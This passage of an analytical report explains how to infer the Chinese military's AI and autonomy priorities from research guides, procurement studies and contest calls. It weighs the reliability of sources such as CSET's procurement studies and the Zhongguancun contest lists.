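Specifications, like the entries in the 2022 guide, give the most detail. The funder knows what it needs well enough to set a pass mark, which a reader can compare with existing technology to see how ambitious the project is. The PLA's requests for proposals can be just as specific. CSET's *China's Military AI Wish List* describes requests for sensitive capabilities in space, cyber and "cognitive" operations, mostly with small budgets and often with deadlines of three to six months. Such short deadlines leave little time for basic research, so the buyer probably expects an adaptation of existing technology. The eye-tracking project, with two years and a readiness level of 5, is at an earlier stage.

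A specification may describe one component in great detail but omit the system that the component belongs to, as with the seven entries that feed into project 31511060401. A topic title contains no numbers but can be more informative about the overall aim. Where a funder has published both kinds of document on a subject, it makes sense to read them together.

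## Inferring priorities in AI and autonomy from the guides

Analysts have written much about what the Chinese military wants from AI, but very little of this work draws on Special Zone documents. Clay's 2020 article for The Diplomat quotes one Special Zone call, but the quoted passages name no technology. The larger studies use documents from other bodies, mostly procurement notices. Their conclusions may well hold for the Special Zone too, but nobody has shown that they do.

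### What analysts have concluded, and from what

Clay draws conclusions about the PLA's methods rather than its choice of technologies. Clay thought the PLA was willing to change how it develops weapons. Clay also thought the S&T Commission and the EDD were coordinating to some degree, because Spark Topics and Rapid Support appeared at about the same time. This evidence is thin, because two offices under the same leaders could launch similar schemes in the same spring without consulting each other. Clay thought it was too early to judge results.

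*The Competitive Challenge of Military-Civil Fusion*, Kania's (2023) testimony to a US congressional commission, addresses autonomy more directly. Kania credits the S&T Commission's Rapid Response group with supporting work on drone swarming and autonomy, as well as the response to COVID-19. She dates the group to 2017, a year earlier than de La Bruyère does. This support is decent evidence that the Commission wanted autonomous systems from commercial suppliers. However, her account of the group does not mention the Special Zone, and she warns that the Party has tightened its control of information and that its announcements can overstate progress.

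CSET's introduction to SASTIND's 2018 guide presents the topics as technologies of interest to the Chinese military. That is reasonable given the agency's role, but SASTIND's stated aim in the guide is to strengthen the defence industry's technology reserves. The guide does not record any PLA request for a particular topic.

CSET's two procurement studies have much larger samples. *Pulling Back the Curtain on China's Military-Civil Fusion* (McFaul, Bresnick and Chou, 2025) examined the PLA's contract award notices, and the 2026 wish-list study examined its requests for proposals.

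| Work | Documents | Sample | Special Zone documents |
|---|---|---|---|
| The Diplomat (Clay) | Calls and official media reports | Not a systematic sample | One call, Spark Topics |
| Kania | Open sources on military-civil fusion | Not a systematic sample | None named in her account of the Rapid Response group |
| CSET's translation | SASTIND guide, June 2018 | 41 numbered topics | None |
| McFaul and colleagues | PLA award notices, 2023–24 | 2,857 notices | None mentioned |
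| CSET wish-list study | PLA requests for proposals, 2023–24 | More than 9,000 requests | None mentioned |

McFaul and colleagues found 1,560 contract winners, 338 of which won at least two. The 2,090 notices that give a price total $535.5 million, an average of about $256,000 each. China spends several hundred billion dollars a year on its military, so these contracts are a tiny part of that spending.

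The researchers used Chinese keywords to find candidate notices, then classified each one by keywords in its title and by asking a language model whether the purchase fitted their definition of AI-related. When the two results disagreed, a person decided. The definition includes data collection and hardware that may support AI, and the title keywords include "software", "data" and "server". The 2,857 notices are therefore for purchases that could help the PLA use AI, many of which may not be for AI systems.

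The study is most useful on suppliers. State-owned companies and defence-affiliated research institutions took eleven of the top fifteen places, but almost three-quarters of the 338 repeat winners were firms that reported no state ownership. The study is less reliable on growth. It reports a 16% rise in notices between May–December 2023 and the same months of 2024, but its own counts, 1,039 and 1,249, give 20%.

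The wish-list study used a similar method to select requests, then reviewed a large subset of them. It reports an emphasis on decision support for commanders, detecting ships and submarines, countering US space systems, and making and detecting deepfakes. It does not count requests by task, because many were too vague or covered several tasks. The emphasis is therefore a judgement of what recurred, which is useful because it is based on reading so many requests, but it is not a ranking.

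The study is a poor guide to priorities in autonomy because it leaves most requests for robots and autonomous vehicles to later work. It includes them only where they served a task such as reconnaissance or communications. One such request was for a system to control more than 80 airborne assets at once, over more than 200 miles. Readers cannot check the requests because the documents are no longer online and the study omits citations to them.

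Dividing the 2,857 awards by the 9,000 requests does not reliably show what share of requests led to contracts. The requests include advance notices of intent as well as tenders, so one purchase may appear more than once, and a request from late 2024 could have led to an award in 2025. Almost all the documents were procurement announcements, notices of intent, requests for quotations or open tenders, so a Special Zone project guide would probably have fallen outside the study even if it had been public.

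### How much a public guide can leave out

The public part of a programme may cover only a small share of its research directions. According to Nanchang Hangkong University, the guide to the 173 fund has 403 directions, of which 19 (4.7%) are public, 295 are in class A and 89 are in class B.

The university does not define classes A and B. The guide has a separate "public" class, so A and B are presumably not public, but they are not necessarily classified. The funder might circulate them only among approved institutions. Until someone finds the 173 guide's own definitions, it is safest to call A and B "outside the public class".

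Suppose that five of the 19 public directions, or 26%, were about AI. AI's share of the whole guide could be as low as 1%, if none of the other 384 directions were about AI, or as high as 97%, if all of them were. A random sample of 19 would narrow that range considerably, but someone chose these directions as fit to publish and probably held back the ones closest to weapons.

Military AI comes first in the university's list of fields, which shows that the funder wanted such research. But the university does not give a count for each field or explain the order.

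Readers can detect selective publication by comparing the published entries with the size of the whole guide, preferably using totals by class. If the guide's size is unknown, they can check for signs of missing entries, such as the gaps in project numbers in the 2022 list from Zhejiang Gongshang University. If entries are missing, any percentage applies only to the public part of the guide.

### A contest where AI's share seems to double

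Comparing calls from different years is also problematic. The Zhongguancun emerging-fields contest, named after Beijing's technology district, publishes technical needs and invites solutions. In the first batch of 2020, 7 of the 55 needs were in AI and big data and 5 were in unmanned systems, together 22%. A 2025 compilation lists 47 needs, with 13 in AI and big data and 8 in unmanned systems, together 45%.

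The traceable sponsors are civilian. China Daily's *4th Zhongguancun Emerging Field Challenge unveiled* (2020) describes the contest as one of four in the Chinatorch Challenge. Northwest A&F University (2020) forwarded the call in *转发第五届中国创新挑战赛暨中关村第四届新兴领域专题赛需求公告*, which lists a telephone number for the science ministry's Torch Center. In 2025 the Torch Center, by then part of the industry ministry, announced that year's parent competition in *关于举办第十四届中国创新创业大赛的通知* (2025). The 2020 and 2025 notices to entrants mention neither the S&T Commission nor the Special Zone.

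It is harder to tell who set the problems, because the 2025 forms name the organising committee instead of the requester. Some of the needs look military. One is for software that sorts pulse data, of the kind radars produce, and identifies the target's model, operating state and individual unit. Another has a title about demolishing buildings, but the software must also predict damage to equipment and underground facilities. A military unit could well have asked for these, but the forms do not show which one, or whether it had any link to the Special Zone.

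Readers can avoid naming the wrong funder by tracing the parent competition and checking whether the requester's name is real or a stand-in. The submission address doesn't identify the funder, because entrants in both years sent their papers to Haidian, where the Special Zone also took proposals.

The organising committee announced 39 needs on September 26, in *信息技术与安全专项赛需求公告* (2025), and another eight on October 20. The compilation, *信息技术与安全专项赛需求汇编* (2025), combines the two batches for a total of 47.

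The first digit of each need's number indicates its field. By that count, 17 of the first 39 needs in 2025 (44%) were in AI or unmanned systems, compared with 22% in the first batch of 2020, so differences between batches do not explain the rise.

Different categories of needs could explain some of the increase. In 2025 every need was a technical problem, while the 2020 batch had 40 technical problems and 15 needs for promoting existing technology. Even if all 12 of the AI and unmanned needs in 2020 were technical problems, they made up 30% of that category, well below the 45% in 2025.

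A more serious difficulty is that the 2025 documents cover only a sub-contest on "information technology and security", whereas the 2020 notice has no such restriction. A sub-contest with that name would probably attract AI problems, and any others held that year may have had fewer. Without the lists for the rest of the 2025 contest, the two percentages do not establish a trend.

The organisers' labels are also loose. Their information security category includes a tool for analysing drone video and three tools for detecting AI-generated images, text and audio. They put the demolition software, which uses neural networks, under "other", an unmanned excavator under manufacturing, and an unmanned air sampler under chemical safety. Adding these seven would bring the 2025 total to 28 of 47, or 60%. The 2020 notice gives only totals by field, so nobody can use it to recount that year the same way.

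The 47 needs seem to come from only eight submitters. Three digits in the middle of each need's number appear to identify who submitted it, because needs that share those digits tend to share a subject. For example, needs with 012 mostly concern nuclear, chemical and biological hazards, and those with 031 mostly concern imagery and intelligence data. These two codes account for 11 of the 21 AI and unmanned needs. If the codes do identify submitters, a few organisations joining or leaving could change the contest's apparent priorities.

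### Policy language and real requirements

Officials often copy phrases from national plans into calls for research. The Zhongguancun notices of 2020 and 2025 open with the same words about carrying out the innovation-driven development strategy and guiding research on frontier technologies. Someone who read only the 2025 notice might mistake them for a new priority.

Topics in the guides can also come from national plans. Kania notes that a 2017 plan for military-civil fusion in science and technology emphasised intelligent unmanned systems and brain-inspired intelligence. SASTIND's 2018 guide has a theme on brain-machine intelligence. SASTIND may have wanted this research for its own reasons, but it also had good reason to show it was following national policy.

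Counting topics with a fashionable word like "intelligent" in the title can overstate the priority given to AI. In CSET's translation of SASTIND's guide, 11 of the 41 numbered topics have "intelligent" or "intelligentized" in the title, but two of those are about managing energy and power supplies.

An analyst can detect copied language by searching for the phrase in earlier plans and in calls from unrelated bodies, then checking what remains of the entry without it. A performance target, a budget or a named product is much harder to copy from a plan. CSET found PLA requests for chips designed by Nvidia and AMD, and for models from the Chinese company DeepSeek. Such requests are better evidence of what a unit wanted than references to intelligent warfare. *The National Security Case for Limiting China's Access to Advanced U.S. Compute* (McFaul and Bresnick, 2026) later used the procurement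 documents to argue for tighter limits on China's access to American chips.

### A call is not a capability

A call for a technology often suggests that the requester does not have it yet. The Zhongguancun forms have a field for existing work (现有基础情况), where requesters sometimes say this explicitly. One requester seeking a small unmanned rescue boat states that most existing products need manual control and navigate poorly on their own. Another had already trained an AI model on Nvidia hardware and wanted help to train it efficiently on Huawei's 910B chips. A careless reader could mistake these requests for evidence that an autonomous rescue fleet and a model trained on Chinese chips already exist.

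These statements have their own bias, since a requester who wants help has a reason to make the gap sound large. They also describe the situation when someone filled in the form, and the boat might exist by December 2026.

Checking whether a project advanced means finding its starting point in the call and then looking for evidence of a later stage, such as a test, a delivery or a unit using the equipment. CSET states that the requests it examined do not show whether any proposal produced a workable system that the PLA adopted.

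### Confirming that someone paid for the work

An award notice is the best public evidence that a project went beyond a call for proposals. McFaul and colleagues could extract the project title, winner, other bidders and often the price from such notices. A notice with those details shows that the PLA chose a supplier for a particular job, but not that the supplier delivered.

A contest prize is weaker evidence of a priority because it may not include a contract. In the 2025 Zhongguancun contest, some requesters offered only a place on a list of preferred suppliers. Others offered the top three entrants a chance to enter the purchasing process if they met the targets.

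Papers and patents list research grants in their funding statements. If a statement cites the same project number as an entry in a guide, the funder almost certainly supported that topic. Without a matching guide entry, the number is much less useful, because authors often list every grant that helped fund their team. The study of depression and music mentioned earlier cites two codes that look like defence grants, but they are weak evidence that the military asked for research on music.

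University staff pages can reveal projects that have not yet produced a paper. The *Research Projects* section of Lei Zhao's staff page, for example, lists an S&T Commission project that began at China University of Mining and Technology in December 2025.

Asterisks replace the title in the entry, so it confirms an award but does not show that the work involves AI. The researcher belongs to the School of Information and Control Engineering, which would fit a project on autonomy, but also one on radio links or mining machinery. The project number, 2025-15918, may be the university's own reference, so it does not show that the Commission funded thousands of projects that year.

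A later paper or patent that cites the number could reveal the project's subject. The project could count as evidence of the Special Zone's priorities only if the paper or patent also named the Special Zone or matched one of its guides.
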